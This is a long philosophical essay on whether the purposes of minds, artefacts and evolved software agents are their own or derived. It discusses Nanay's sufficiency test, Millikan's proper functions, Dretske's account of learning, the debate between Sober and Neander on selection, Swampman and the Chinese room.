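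If people are like coin testers, a complete history might still leave a purpose unsettled. Many animals, from fish to humans, have special wiring that responds to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that they have it because such a pattern in nature usually means another animal is facing them. Dennett asks whether to call the wiring a predator detector or a detector of predators, mates and rivals. He thinks that only its normal operation in nature can favor one answer, and that when this supports both equally, neither is the true one.

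### Nanay's test of sufficiency

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, looks for the flaw in the comparison between selection and a programmer. He agrees that selection has no plan, but he doesn't think this matters as long as selection explains our intentionality in the same way that a programmer's design explains a computer's. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection can explain an individual's traits, but Nanay grants that it can when he makes his main objection.

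Nanay thinks that when people call a computer's intentionality derived, they mean that the programmer's work is sufficient to explain it. He argues that a partial explanation is not enough. His shirt is white partly because he managed not to drip coffee on it that morning. His care with the coffee is external to the shirt and helps to explain its colour, but nobody would call the colour derived. Almost anything can help to explain almost anything else, so if a partial external explanation were enough, "derived" would apply to nearly every property of nearly every object.

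Nanay's test is whether the fact that an object was designed is sufficient to explain its function, meaning what it is supposed to do. Design is never sufficient to explain what an object actually does, since a corkscrew opens bottles only if somebody knows how to use it, and a computer calculates only if it has power. But a corkscrew in a drawer, or in the hands of someone who can't work it, still has the function of opening bottles, and to explain that function we need to know only that somebody designed it for that purpose.

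He compares three explanations:

- **A single artefact.** Someone designed this object to do F, so this object has the function of doing F.
- **A mass-produced artefact.** Someone designed objects of type X to do F. This object is an X, so it has the function of doing F.
- **An evolved trait.** Selection favoured past traits of type X because they did F. This trait is an X, so it has the function of doing F.

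Nanay finds the two explanations of artefacts unproblematic. An evolved trait such as the heart is harder to explain, because selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, not on the person's own heart. The ancestors' history explains the function of the present heart only if all these hearts are the same type of thing, and Nanay argues that a defender of Dennett has no acceptable way to say what makes them the same type.

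The usual answer is that hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood. That is circular here, because the heart's function is what needs to be explained.

We can't identify a heart by its shape or structure either. A fish's heart has one auricle (a chamber that receives blood), an amphibian's has two, and a mammal's has two auricles and two separate ventricles. Even within one species, a badly malformed heart is still a heart. It may not pump, so we can't identify it by what it does.

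The remaining possibility is descent. Two traits might be of the same type if copies of the same genes code for them or, since genes don't build a trait alone, if the traits also share a course of development. But this groups too much together. An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have a common origin, but one is a wing and the other is a leg. We could count only recent ancestors, but that would also separate the eagle's eye from the amphibian's eye, and those do seem to be the same type of trait. Nanay says the only relevant difference is that selection continued to favour eyes for the same thing, whereas it came to favour forelimbs for something new. To decide which ancestors are recent enough, we therefore already have to know what selection favoured the trait for, which is its function, so the explanation is circular again.

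Nanay concludes that a programmer's design is enough to explain a computer's function, but selection is not enough to explain the function of a mind, so the computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not. He stresses that this removes one argument for treating the two alike, but doesn't show that computers cannot think or that their intentionality differs from ours. He thinks it is more promising to argue that not all computer intentionality is derived, since some artificial intelligence systems had acquired impressive capacities without built-in routines.

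### Where a defender of Dennett can resist

Nanay is less strict with corkscrews than with hearts. A corkscrew that leaves the factory with a straight rod instead of a spiral can't open a bottle and doesn't look like other corkscrews, but it is still a faulty corkscrew because it was made on a corkscrew production line. If an object's origin can settle its type here, a defender of Dennett can reasonably ask why it can't do so for a malformed heart.

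Several philosophers developed replies of this kind after Nanay extended his argument to all theories that define function by the history of a type of trait. In *Modality and Function* (2011), Kiritani answered that traits can be grouped by common descent without appealing to what they are supposed to do. This answer alone doesn't solve the problem of the wing and the foreleg. To address that problem, Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg proposed in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (2012) to start from lineages, such as the one that contains a woman's heart, her mother's and her daughter's, and to divide each lineage according to what selection favoured at different times. Where selection favoured pumping, the organs in that stretch of the lineage have the function of pumping and belong to one type. Because selection explains both their function and their type, neither has to explain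 the other.

Nanay (2012), in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context*, replied that we cannot pick out a lineage without using types. We must identify an organ in a mother's body as a heart before we can put it in the same lineage as her daughter's heart. He prefers to define a trait's function, without reference to ancestors, by what that very trait would do if things were slightly different and how this would affect the organism's fitness.

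He could have cited his critics Rosenberg and Neander in support. Their 2009 paper, *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?*, had argued that very many judgements about which traits share an origin depend on earlier judgements about function. For example, the tiny bones of the mammalian ear descend from jaw bones and ultimately from the gill arches of jawless fish. On Neander's view, they are ear bones partly because of their role in hearing.

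Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, avoids this problem by linking organs one generation at a time. If a man's kidneys are in the same lineage as his parents' kidneys, and theirs are in the same lineage as his grandparents', then his are in the same lineage as his grandparents'. Repeating this step gives a lineage millions of years long without any direct comparison of its two ends. Each step requires only that the child's organ grew through mechanisms inherited from the parents. Biologists can describe that inheritance in terms of genes, cells and chemical signals, without mentioning what the organ is for. The mechanisms may change completely over long periods, but they change very little between a parent and a child.

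Capraru's chain of small steps avoids the circularity. A line of parents and offspring runs from the amphibian's foreleg to the eagle's wing, and in the later part of that line, selection favoured limbs that were good for flying. That is enough to explain the wing's function without first deciding which ancestors had wings. If so, selection can pass Nanay's test for traits such as wings and hearts, and his case against the comparison with a programmer is much weaker.

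An explanation may pass the sufficiency test for the heart or memory but fail it for a particular goal. Selection might be sufficient to explain why human memory has the function of storing useful information, but not why a woman is trying to remember where she parked. Similarly, the makers' work explains why the robot's planning system has the function of protecting the sleeper. But it may not be sufficient to explain an alliance that the robot forms in its third century, with a machine nobody foresaw, to secure a fuel supply that did not exist when the robot was built. If applied to one goal at a time, the test could count some of the robot's goals as its own, which would contradict the first premise of Dennett's argument.

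### Two meanings of "derived"

On the broader meaning, a purpose is derived if any outside source made or selected the system for it. Dennett's conclusion about people depends on this meaning. An investigator could show that a purpose is derived by finding just one such source, and the franchise-holder's purchase order would be enough. Showing that it is underived would require a history like the shipping error, in which the capacity was present by accident and nothing had yet favoured it. Complex capacities rarely arise that way, so records of origin would show almost every purpose to be derived. They could not support Watson's contrast between a thermostat and an agent that evolved under his scoring rule.

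On Nanay's narrower meaning, a purpose is derived only if the outside source is sufficient to explain it. An investigator who has found a source therefore also needs the design as it stood when the designer finished, and a record of what changed afterwards, to see whether the purpose was already settled. The inner states of the finished system won't show this. In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) notes that even Adams and Aizawa, whom he is criticising, concede that derived and underived representations differ only in how they got their content. He concludes that the distinction is unimportant for cognition, but for someone asking about origins, the concession means that the evidence has to be historical.

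An experimenter could test sufficiency more directly by building several systems from one design and running them in very different surroundings. If they all came to pursue the same end, the design would probably be sufficient to explain it. If they came to pursue different ends, something in their separate histories must have made the difference. The surroundings have to differ in ways that could affect the systems' ends, because similar surroundings might produce the same end in every copy even if the design left it open.

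If the designer never wrote the purpose down or was surprised by it, that is much weaker evidence that the purpose arose from the system's own history. Someone who writes a short program to calculate pi may not know the thousandth digit, but the program is enough to determine it.

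## How selection and learning could give a system purposes of its own

A purpose that a designer's work cannot fully explain still needs an explanation. Philosophers who think that a system's history can give it purposes have mostly looked to selection and learning, as Watson also did. In both processes, a part or a behavior can persist because of what it did before.

### Functions and past effects

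A polar bear's fur keeps it warm and also weighs it down. We say that the fur is for warmth and that the weight is a side effect, although the fur always does both. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the difference lies in why the fur is there. On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Polar bears have fur because it keeps them warm, not because it is heavy.

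The word "because" causes trouble here, since the warmth that a cub will get from its fur next winter cannot have made the fur grow this autumn. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright left this unexplained. He denied that he was talking about what similar things had done in the past, so he needed a present fact to explain a present trait. Millikan makes the explanation historical. A cub has fur because its ancestors' fur kept them warm, and they lived to have furry offspring. A trait's etiological function is a past effect of this kind, one that explains why the trait is there. ("Etiology" means the study of causes.)

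Millikan's own term is "proper function". She explains in *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014) that "proper" has its old sense of "own", as in "property". Leaving out many refinements, an item can have a function F in either of two ways:

- **Direct proper function.** The item is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
- **Derived proper function.** The item is the product of an earlier device that had the function of bringing about F, and that normally does this by producing items of this sort.

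Millikan defines a thing's function by its history mainly because things can fail to do what they are for. A can opener that can't open a can is a defective can opener. The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function by what it can contribute to a larger system, so by his definition the broken can opener doesn't have the function of opening cans. His definition also gives clouds the function of producing rain in the water cycle, though clouds have no purpose. Defining a thing's function as whatever things of its type usually do wouldn't work either, because camouflage has the function of hiding small animals from predators, and in many species predators eat most of the animals anyway.

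Millikan thinks that even if we define a thing's function as what it would do in normal conditions, we need history to say which conditions are normal. Normal conditions differ between species, since a mouse runs from a cat, but not under water, where a shark behaves normally. Nor can they be the average conditions in which mice live. If somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, and the last mouse's main disposition under "normal conditions" would be to explode. In her view, any workable definition has to mention the conditions in which the behaviour of earlier mice helped them to survive.

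Suppose one of Watson's agents walks into a container that holds a harm. Its movement alone does not show whether it failed to avoid the harm or succeeded in entering a container. If earlier agents left offspring because their memory nodes kept them out of harms, then this agent's node has the function of keeping it out of harms, and the node has failed. A record of the agent's ancestors would therefore show what counts as failure.

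A drawback of this account is that a trait has no function when it first appears. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, give the example of a bacterium with a mutation that lets it digest a new type of sugar. The mutation helps the bacterium at once, but selection has not yet favoured it, so on Millikan's account it has no function. They find this counterintuitive and prefer to define functions by regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. Millikan accepts the even stranger consequence that if an exact double of a person were assembled by chance, none of its parts would have a purpose.

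In Watson's program, the first useful memory node would have had no function, but a copy that an offspring inherited because the node had been useful would have had one. This distinction is odd if we want to know how useful the node is, but less odd if we want to know where its purpose came from. A random mutation produced the first node, before the agents' interactions with their environment had any part in its being there.

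### Functions that come from a producer

In Millikan's theory, the first thermostat got its function from its maker's intention. It had no direct proper function because it wasn't a copy of anything. An intention's own function is to bring about what the person intends. The maker intended to keep a room at a steady temperature by means of the thermostat, so the thermostat acquired that function. It would have had this function even if it had never worked. Millikan's example is Christopher Robin's train brake, which was a brake although it hadn't worked yet.

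A designed device can therefore have a function that nothing has ever performed, but an evolved memory node has the direct function of avoiding harms only if earlier nodes helped agents avoid them. To learn what a new device is for, an investigator would look for evidence of what its maker intended. For an evolved trait, they would look for evidence of what the ancestors did and whether they left offspring because of it.

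A designed thing can have both direct and derived functions, though. If a factory keeps copying a thermostat because earlier ones kept houses warm, the later copies have a direct function as well as the one derived from the designer. Millikan would call even the first thermostat's function "its own", because she holds that every artefact made for a purpose has that purpose as one of its proper functions. Her sense of "own" separates what a thing is for from what it merely happens to do. Watson's sense also excludes purposes that came ready-made from somebody else, so showing that a system has a proper function doesn't show that it has an intrinsic purpose in his sense. To show that, an investigator has to know how the system acquired the function.

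An item can have one function from its history of selection and another from someone's intentions, and the two can conflict. Millikan gives the example of a lie. Declarative sentences have spread in a language because hearers often got true beliefs from them, so the liar's sentence has the function of producing a true belief. It also has the function of producing a false one, because the liar intends it to. Similarly, an agent that evolved in somebody's program could have one function from its ancestry and another from the person who ran the program.

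A derived proper function need not come from anyone's intention. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, works through Millikan's example of honeybees, which dance to direct other bees to nectar. Selection gave bees a mechanism whose functions are to produce a dance that matches where the bee found nectar, to send other bees there, and so to bring in nectar. If a bee finds nectar to the southeast and dances accordingly, that dance has the function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has danced in quite that way before. The dance gets this function from the mechanism that produced it and from the location of the nectar.

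The dance's function is "derived" in the sense that it depends on the function of the mechanism in the bee. This differs from "derived intentionality", since no maker or user had the dance in mind. Roloff uses the same reasoning to explain how people can think about things that played no part in human evolution, such as microwave ovens. Selection could have favoured a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever a person comes across, and a new concept would get its function from that mechanism.

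Having a function is also not enough for aboutness. Millikan points out that a stomach has the purpose of digesting food but is not about food. In her view, aboutness requires a representation of the purpose, drawn from a set of possible representations that would guide other mechanisms to different results. The bee's dance qualifies, because a different dance would have sent the other bees elsewhere. But the dancer does not seem to understand its own dance. The other bees fly straight to the nectar, while the dancer returns by the roundabout route it took when it first found the nectar.

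*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects to Millikan's claim that there is no interesting theoretical line between biological purposes and the purposes people have in mind. On its account, a person's intention is purposeful as an immediate cause of action, and the brain mechanism behind the intention is purposeful because of its evolutionary history. If that is right, we could learn from a complete selection history what a system's parts are for and still not know what the system is trying to do.

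### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske wanted to explain how the meaning of an inner state could help explain what an organism does. As Dennett relates, Dretske began with signs such as a ringing doorbell, which normally indicates that somebody is pressing the button but doesn't when a short circuit sets it off. Even then, the bell is supposed to indicate a visitor, because people installed it for that purpose. Dretske called this an assigned function. An organism's inner states would need functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions, and he thought that learning could provide them.

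In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses Dretske's theory to ask which machine-learning systems are agents. The theory sets three conditions for action: an internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. Dretske calls such a state an "indicator", and learning recruits it to control the behaviour.

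Experiments on taste show how this could work in an animal that learns to avoid a food. Garcia (1981) recalls giving rats sweet water to drink and then injecting them with a drug that made them ill. The rats came to avoid the taste, even when the injection came as much as 30 minutes after the drink. In Dretske's terms, the steps for one rat would be:

1. The rat's senses put it into a certain inner state, R, when it tastes sweet water. R indicates sweetness, but it does not yet make the rat refuse anything.
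2. The rat drinks the sweet water and later becomes ill.
3. The illness changes the rat's brain so that R now makes it stop drinking. This change involves R because R was the state that occurred when the rat drank sweet water.
4. R now has the function of indicating sweet water. If a drug later made plain water taste sweet, R would occur without any sweet water, and the rat would be representing its drink wrongly.

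A physiologist could explain today's refusal by tracing the nerve signals from R to the muscles, without mentioning sweetness. Dretske calls an event that sets off a movement its triggering cause. His term for whatever arranged the system so that this trigger produces this movement is the structuring cause. To explain why R leads to refusal and not to drinking, we have to mention what R indicated when the rat fell ill, so R's content is part of the explanation of the rat's behaviour.

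The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, and it controls the furnace because an engineer knew this and wired it to do so. The rat's brain, however, changed without anyone, including the rat, knowing that R indicated sweetness. The experimenter arranged the drink and the injection but did not have to find R or connect it to anything.

Another of Garcia's experiments had the opposite result. Rats that lacked thiamine, a vitamin, received an injection of it after drinking sweet water, and they came to drink more of the sweet water. Two rats with the same inherited traits could therefore come to treat the same taste in opposite ways because of what had happened to each of them. But their individual histories would not explain why illness discourages a rat from drinking and relief from a deficiency encourages it. Each rat presumably inherited those responses, so its learned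 goal is its own in a way that its standard of success is not.

Because learning relies on inherited equipment, the source of learned functions is disputed. Roloff argues that selection favoured the mechanisms of learning for producing useful behaviour, and that learned behaviour gets its function from those mechanisms, just as a bee's dance gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. Justin Garson and David Papineau think that learning can also confer new functions directly. When an animal tries out different behaviours and keeps those that bring a reward, selection occurs within a single lifetime.

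Garson and Papineau use drug-taking as a test case. Rewards normally cause the brain to release dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind whatever the animal has just done. Some drugs raise dopamine whether or not anything rewarding has happened, and so strengthen the connections that led to taking the drug. They say that these connections have acquired the function of making the individual seek the drug, and that this function does not derive from the normal operation of the evolved system. Roloff replies that what a mechanism produces can have a derived function even if the mechanism worked only approximately as it did in the past. Otherwise false beliefs would have no functions, because they don't arise in quite the same way as true beliefs.

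Roloff also says that the two sorts of function are compatible, so we don't have to choose between them in this example. But the evidence to look for depends on where learned functions come from. If lifetime selection confers functions directly, the record of an individual's rewards could be enough to identify a learned purpose. If all learned functions derive from evolved mechanisms, an investigator would also have to find out what selection favoured those mechanisms for.

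Dretske's theory allows an artefact to acquire purposes of its own, but only over time. When Dennett sent him the story of a robot that protects a sleeper for four centuries, Dretske replied that some of the robot's states would probably acquire natural functions through what it learned in its first days or years of service. The functions its engineers gave it would remain assigned, however well the engineers had foreseen its surroundings. He thought people could in principle build an artefact that would later acquire original intentionality, but not one that had it "at the moment of creation".

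On this view, if one robot left the factory with a complete set of responses and another learned the same responses, only the second robot's states would have meanings of their own. We could tell the two apart from a record of what each was like on its first day and what then changed it. According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because being artificial is incompatible with being a product of learning. This may restate the same view rather than retract it, if by "artificial" he meant what the makers had built in, since a machine could then be an artefact while its learned states were not.

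### Training and use

Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske has to draw a line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it has one. Dennett reports that Fodor asked whether a whistle blows when practice ends and the real game begins.

The line between training and what comes after matters because without it the animal can't make mistakes. Suppose the rat's state R also occurs when the rat tastes a certain harmless leaf, which it first meets a week after its illness. If training is over, R means "sweet water", and its occurrence in response to the leaf is an error. If training is still going on, R is coming to indicate the leaf as well, so it means something like "sweet water or this leaf" and there is no error. The same reasoning applies to anything else that might set off R. Rats go on learning all their lives, so there seems to be no moment at which the meaning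 becomes fixed.

Someone can end an artefact's learning period by switching off whatever allows it to learn. This makes a real difference, because nothing that happens afterwards can change what a given inner state causes. But a person chose the moment, and it would be strange if a machine had no meanings of its own until its makers decided to stop it from learning.

Fodor's objection damages the claim that learned states have exact meanings more than the claim that learning gives an animal purposes. A rat that has avoided sweet water for months is avoiding something, and its illness is part of the reason, even if we can't say precisely when R came to mean "sweet water", just as we can't say precisely when a child becomes an adult. But Dretske wanted learned states to have definite, unique meanings, so this vagueness is a problem for his account.

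Appealing to selection doesn't remove the difficulty. Dennett points out that a wrist bone in the panda's ancestors became a sort of thumb, and that an inherited representation could likewise come to mean something else as a species entered a new environment. No event in evolution fixes the meaning. Dennett accepts this because he thinks there is often no fact about exactly what a state means.

### The newly hatched cuckoo

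Fodor's second objection was that Dretske's account gives no meaning to inborn states. The cuckoo chick that Dennett contrasts with a human murderer is a good test, because it starts ejecting eggs before it could have learned what eggs become or what pushing does to them. If only learning can recruit an indicator to control behaviour, then whatever state an egg produces in the chick means nothing to it.

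Dretske accepted this. "I don't think there are, or can be, innate concepts or beliefs," he wrote to Dennett. In his view, we appeal to beliefs and desires to explain patterns of behaviour that an individual acquired during its life, and the cuckoo's behaviour has another sort of explanation. He treated plants similarly. Butlin mentions his example of the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some internal state of the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but few people would call that state a thought.

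Butlin doesn't think such examples defend the learning requirement satisfactorily. They show that we are reluctant to call plants and thermostats agents, but we could have reasons for that other than their lack of learning. For example, a gilia doesn't try another way of changing colour if something prevents the first, so it would fail the tests of purpose that Watson used. The cuckoo is a harder case for Dretske because its behaviour looks so purposive.

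Dennett thinks that what the chick does has meaning for the chick, even though the chick has no inkling of it. His main argument is that Dretske's account of learning applies equally well to the chick's ancestors. Some ancestral chicks had an inner state that was correlated with eggs and made them push. They left more offspring than the others because the things they pushed were eggs, and that is why the same state makes chicks push today.

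Dretske could insist on one difference between the rat and the cuckoo chick. The rat that now avoids sweet water is the same rat that drank it and fell ill, so what R indicated to that rat explains why its behaviour changed. No cuckoo chick changed from ignoring eggs to ejecting them, and the states that indicated eggs in the past were in earlier birds. Dennett's reply succeeds only if what happened to those birds explains why this chick ejects eggs, and philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection can explain that.

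### What selection explains about an individual

The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population but not why any particular individual has it. On his view, selection resembles auditions for a choir that admits only people who can sing a high C. The auditions explain why everyone in the choir can sing the note, but not why Maria, one of the sopranos, can, since she could before she auditioned.

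Nanay illustrates Sober's reasoning with a family. A mother has a son and a daughter, and a mutation gives the daughter a useful new trait, A. The son dies young because he lacks A. The daughter survives and has a child who also has A. The child has A because it inherited the mutation that occurred in its mother, and its uncle's death made no difference to that. Selection eliminates some individuals, but on this view their elimination cannot give others their traits.

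Sober and his main opponent, Karen Neander, both take selection to be only the sorting of individuals by their success in the environment, and they disagree about whether this sorting itself helps to explain an individual's traits. Some of the wider disagreement could still be about words. Nanay mentions that the philosopher David Hull defined selection more broadly, as repeated cycles of copying and interaction with the environment. If selection includes copying with variation, it clearly helps to explain an individual's traits.

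Neander concedes that when selection acts only once on ready-made variants, it does not explain their structure. In Nanay's example, the fastest-growing type of clay crystal takes over a pool without changing its structure, so its success explains nothing about that structure. Neander argues that cumulative selection is different, because what survives in one generation is the starting point for new variation in the next.

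Selection can make a trait more likely to arise without causing the mutation that completes it. Suppose that a useful trait requires two mutations, one after the other, and that the second occurs in one birth in 10,000. In a population with 1,000 births per generation, if only about one of those births is to a carrier of the first mutation, the chance that somebody is born with both in a given generation is about 1 in 10,000. If selection has spread the first mutation to the whole population, the chance is about 1 in 10, which is about a thousand times higher.

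A defender of Sober can accept the arithmetic and still deny the conclusion. The spread of the first mutation explains why somebody with the complete trait came to exist, but not why that individual, born to those parents, has it. If the first mutation had not spread, that individual would probably never have existed, which is different from existing without the trait.

Nanay lists Dretske as siding with Sober, and Millikan with Neander. Nanay had defended Neander's position, but in 2006 he wrote that it looked "rather shaky" after arguments by Sober and Denis Walsh. He added that Sober's point about individuals would not by itself defeat Dennett, who can say that selection explains why human beings in general have intentionality without saying that it explains why any particular person has it.

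If Sober is right, it is misleading to call the selection history an individual agent's own. In Watson's program, an agent got its connections from its parent and from random mutation. Discarding the 80 lower-scoring agents in a generation did not change any weights in the 20 that remained. The selection history would belong to the population, and it would explain why agents that avoid harms had become common in that population. We could say that avoiding harms was a purpose of that line of agents, but an individual agent would have that purpose only by belonging to the line.

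This would not remove the agent's proper functions. Millikan requires that an item exist because earlier items did something, and the agent exists partly because its parent succeeded in avoiding harms. Sober's argument rules out explaining by selection why this agent has a useful memory node when it might have lacked one. Learning can explain this kind of difference, since the rat existed before it learned and behaved differently then. Someone who thinks that a purpose is a system's own only if the system's history explains why that very system has it would therefore have a reason to require learning, as Dretske did.

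If Neander is right, the successes and failures of earlier generations help to explain why the agent is as it is. Its ancestral history would then be its own in roughly the way that a family's migration before a woman's birth is part of her history. Dennett's comparison of the cuckoo with the rat would also be much closer. But this would hold only for capacities that selection had built up in steps. If an agent's ability to remember what was in a container had appeared complete in one lucky mutation, selection would only have spread it, as Neander and Sober agree. The smallest of Watson's successful agents had one hidden node and one memory node, so there may have been few steps. To find out whether selection built the ability, someone would have to trace the order in which the mutations arose and check whether selection had spread the earlier ones before the later ones occurred.

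## Whether a system's present nature matters more than its history

Tracing mutations is worth doing only if a system's history bears on whether its purposes are its own. Some philosophers think a system with the right structure would have purposes even if it had no history. Others think a system could have a long history of selection or learning and still have no purposes.

### A duplicate without a past

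The philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It breaks his body down into its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, called Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson still thought the two differed, because Swampman had never met Davidson's friends and so couldn't recognise them. He also did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

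Many people find this hard to accept. If Swampman gets thirsty, walks to the kitchen and fills a glass, it seems perverse to deny that he was trying to get water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mentions an earlier example by Christopher Boorse, who in 1976 imagined a population of rabbits that came into existence by accident. Boorse claimed that we could still say what the parts of these rabbits were for.

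An argument about causes supports the intuition. Science explains events by their causes, so one might expect it to classify things by what they can cause. Swampman's kidneys and brain can do everything that Davidson's could. A past event can affect what happens now only through the traces it has left, and Swampman's body contains an exact match for every trace in Davidson's. Similarly, a hand-wired copy of one of Watson's agents would make the same moves as the evolved original in any grid.

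However, classifying things by their present powers would change biology a good deal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Swampman's kidneys would count as kidneys, but the failed kidneys of many people on dialysis would not. On a historical theory, these patients' kidneys can still have the function of filtering blood even though they fail to perform it.

Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining another freak storm, which assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel in a junkyard. The copy matches the original molecule for molecule, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in the tank. Dretske argues that the gauge isn't failing to do anything, though we are tempted to call it broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. If we can be wrong about the gauge, we may also be wrong about Swampman's thoughts.

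One can agree about the car and still resist the conclusion about Swampman, because he might be conscious. Many philosophers think that what a person experiences at a given moment depends only on the state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato. It presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that state is about something. Dretske avoided this result by holding that consciousness also depends on history. Anyone who finds that implausible has a strong reason to think that at least some states can be about something even in a system with no history.

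### Millikan's standards and a test with two laboratories

Millikan's reply, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), relies on the idea of a "real kind", a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about some of them by studying others. Humans are a real kind because they inherit copies of genes from a common stock and selection has removed many harmful variants. Swampman resembles Davidson for a different reason. By studying Swampman, we could learn that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which we could not learn by studying other people. But Swampman doesn't belong to the human species, and Millikan thinks no science of human psychology covers him.

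Under her theory of functions, the parts of a chance double have no purpose, so nothing in Swampman can go right or wrong. Thinking is no more his brain's function than feeding a cannibal would be. She concludes that he doesn't think at all.

Swampman's present abilities would not settle what his thoughts were about. We might say that a thought is about Davidson's wife because meeting her would trigger it, but a lookalike would trigger it too, and his wife would not if she were well disguised. We would therefore have to specify which meetings count. Davidson's past can help with this because he learned to recognise a particular woman in particular conditions, but Swampman never learned to recognise anyone.

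This is a good argument that Swampman cannot be thinking of one woman rather than her double. It is less convincing about simple purposes. If he snatches his hand from a hot pan and then runs it under the cold tap, we can say what he is trying to do without deciding between two indistinguishable people.

In *What really lives in the swamp?*, Richmond (2025) accepts that Swampman may not be a genuine thinker, but uses him as a version of Davidson without the history, to find out whether explanations in cognitive science depend on history. A frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect, so experimenters can similarly use a dummy to find out which features of real prey matter to the frog, even though the dummy is not prey.

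Richmond imagines that we send Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman, washed and dressed, to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories study their subject's memory and navigation with brain scans, questionnaires and computer models. He sees no way in which the second laboratory would do worse. Its models would predict behaviour just as well and be just as useful to doctors. He concludes that explanations in terms of representation do not rely on selection history, and that we should therefore not define representation by it.

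Some historical theorists say that Swampman starts to learn as soon as he exists and so has a short history. Richmond answers that we can send him to the laboratory sooner. Richmond also notes that when an experiment disables part of a brain, another part may take over its work and hide the loss. He finds nothing that could compensate in this way for Swampman's missing past, especially since the scientists don't know that it is missing.

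Richmond limits his conclusion to explanations of how a system's physical organisation supports its abilities. He grants that a scientist who wants to know how an organism's brain evolved needs to know its history, and Watson's question is closer to that one. Two laboratories, one given an evolved agent and the other a hand-wired copy, would produce equally good models, and neither could tell whether a programmer had chosen the weights. A forged banknote is still a forgery even if it is physically identical to a real one. For Watson, calling a purpose a system's own is partly a claim about where the purpose came from, which Richmond's test cannot detect. The test is a serious objection if calling the purpose the system's own is meant to help explain what the system can do now.

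Swampman is less of a problem for Watson than for Millikan or Dretske. Watson looks at a system's origin to rule out an external source for its purpose. A witness to the lightning strike that created Swampman could do that, but anyone else would reasonably suspect that somebody had copied Davidson. If Swampman has any purposes, they came neither from a designer nor from his own interactions with the world. Watson treats such interactions as a basis for calling a purpose intrinsic, but his argument doesn't require them to be the only basis.

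### Programs and simulated life

The Swampman thought experiment tests whether a system needs a history to have purposes. For an agent whose evolution is fully recorded, the question is whether that history is enough to give it purposes. John Searle's Chinese room argument implies that it isn't.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the book and passes back the shapes the rules prescribe. His replies are good enough to convince the people outside that they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he understands nothing in the messages. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either, because it would also only be following rules for handling symbols.

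Searle's Chinese room argument does not depend on who wrote the rulebook. The man would understand no more Chinese if mutation and selection had produced it over a million generations. Similarly, a clerk could calculate the moves of one of Watson's agents by hand, multiplying sensor readings by weights and adding the results, without knowing that the numbers related to benefits and harms.

Many critics reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still not understand. The critics can reply that someone can carry out a program without being aware of what the whole program achieves. If they are right, the system understands because of how the program is organised, and a system running the same program written by hand would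 understand equally well. So both sides can agree that the program's origin is irrelevant.

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot, so that cameras and motors connect its symbols to the world. As Froese and Ziemke (2009) recount in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Searle thought this made no substantial difference, because the man in the room would just receive some of his symbols from a camera. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad disagreed, and held that a robot's contact with the world is crucial to how its symbols get their meaning.

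Harnad made a similar distinction about artificial life in 1994. He argued that a creature built from unfamiliar materials could really be alive if it interacted with the world in the right ways. But he held that a creature that exists only in a computer is a set of symbols we can interpret as alive, no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot. If he is right, Watson's agents were not looking for food, since there was no food in the computer.

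But simulating something sometimes produces the real thing. A simulated furnace produces no heat, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers, and selection seems more like calculation. Watson's program copied some sets of weights and discarded others because of what the agents controlled by those weights had done, so the selection history was real even though the food was simulated. It is still unclear how to describe the resulting purpose. The agents did evolve to steer towards certain entries in a table, but "finding benefits" may be too generous a name for that.

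### Systems that have to keep themselves going

Harnad's furnace suggests that what a system is physically doing now could matter more than how it came about. One tradition in philosophy and biology develops this idea by asking whether the system has anything at stake. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton explain in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* that the philosopher Hans Jonas thought living things differ from most matter because their existence is precarious. A stone persists without doing anything, but a mouse will soon die unless it keeps obtaining food and water.

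*With Kant, Beyond Kant* traces this approach to Immanuel Kant, who described an organism as an "organised and self-organising being". In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) turn it into a theory of what parts are for. The heart pumps blood to the other organs, which keep the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. Mossio and colleagues call this circle of dependence "closure" and hold that a part's function is what it contributes to the circle. The heart's contribution explains why the heart continues to exist and sets a standard for it, since the rest of the body depends on its pumping.

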